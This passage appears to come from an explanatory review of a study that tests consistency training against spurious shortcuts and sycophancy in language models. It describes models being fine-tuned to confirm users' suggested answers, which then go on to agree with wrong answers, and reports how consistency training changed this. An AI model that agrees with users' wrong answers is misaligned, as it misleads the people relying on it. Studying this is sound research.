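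Consistency training is another family of methods, which trains a model to give consistent answers across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt. It usually needs no correct labels, so it is an attractive way to remove shortcuts. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on restaurant reviews in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on a set in which positive reviews mentioned the ambiance and negative ones did not. The models then generated new training labels by one of five methods, such as choosing their most confident answer or revising a draft. On reviews that broke the pattern, reliance on mentions of ambiance fell in half of the 173 runs, as would be expected by chance.

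This is unsurprising because a model that always follows a shortcut already gives consistent answers. Agreement between those answers cannot show whether the cue should matter.

Two further methods train on pairs of prompts with and without a biasing cue. Matching the model's outputs across each pair reduced reliance on the ambiance cue by an average of 13.2 points, while matching its internal activations increased reliance by 9.5 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Removing the cue also does not make a prompt neutral in this dataset, because training reviews that did not mention ambiance were always negative.

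Both methods also seem to have damaged the models. Across all the experiments, models trained with these two methods averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop following a shortcut without having learned anything better.

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training is neutral towards spurious correlations but makes sycophancy worse. But the two are closely related. To create sycophantic models, they fine-tuned on about 20 maths problems in which the user suggested the right answer and the model confirmed it. The user's suggestion therefore predicted the correct answer perfectly in training, and the models went on to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this behaviour in only 25% of 174 runs.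 It raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without earlier instruction tuning, but the average change was close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions.
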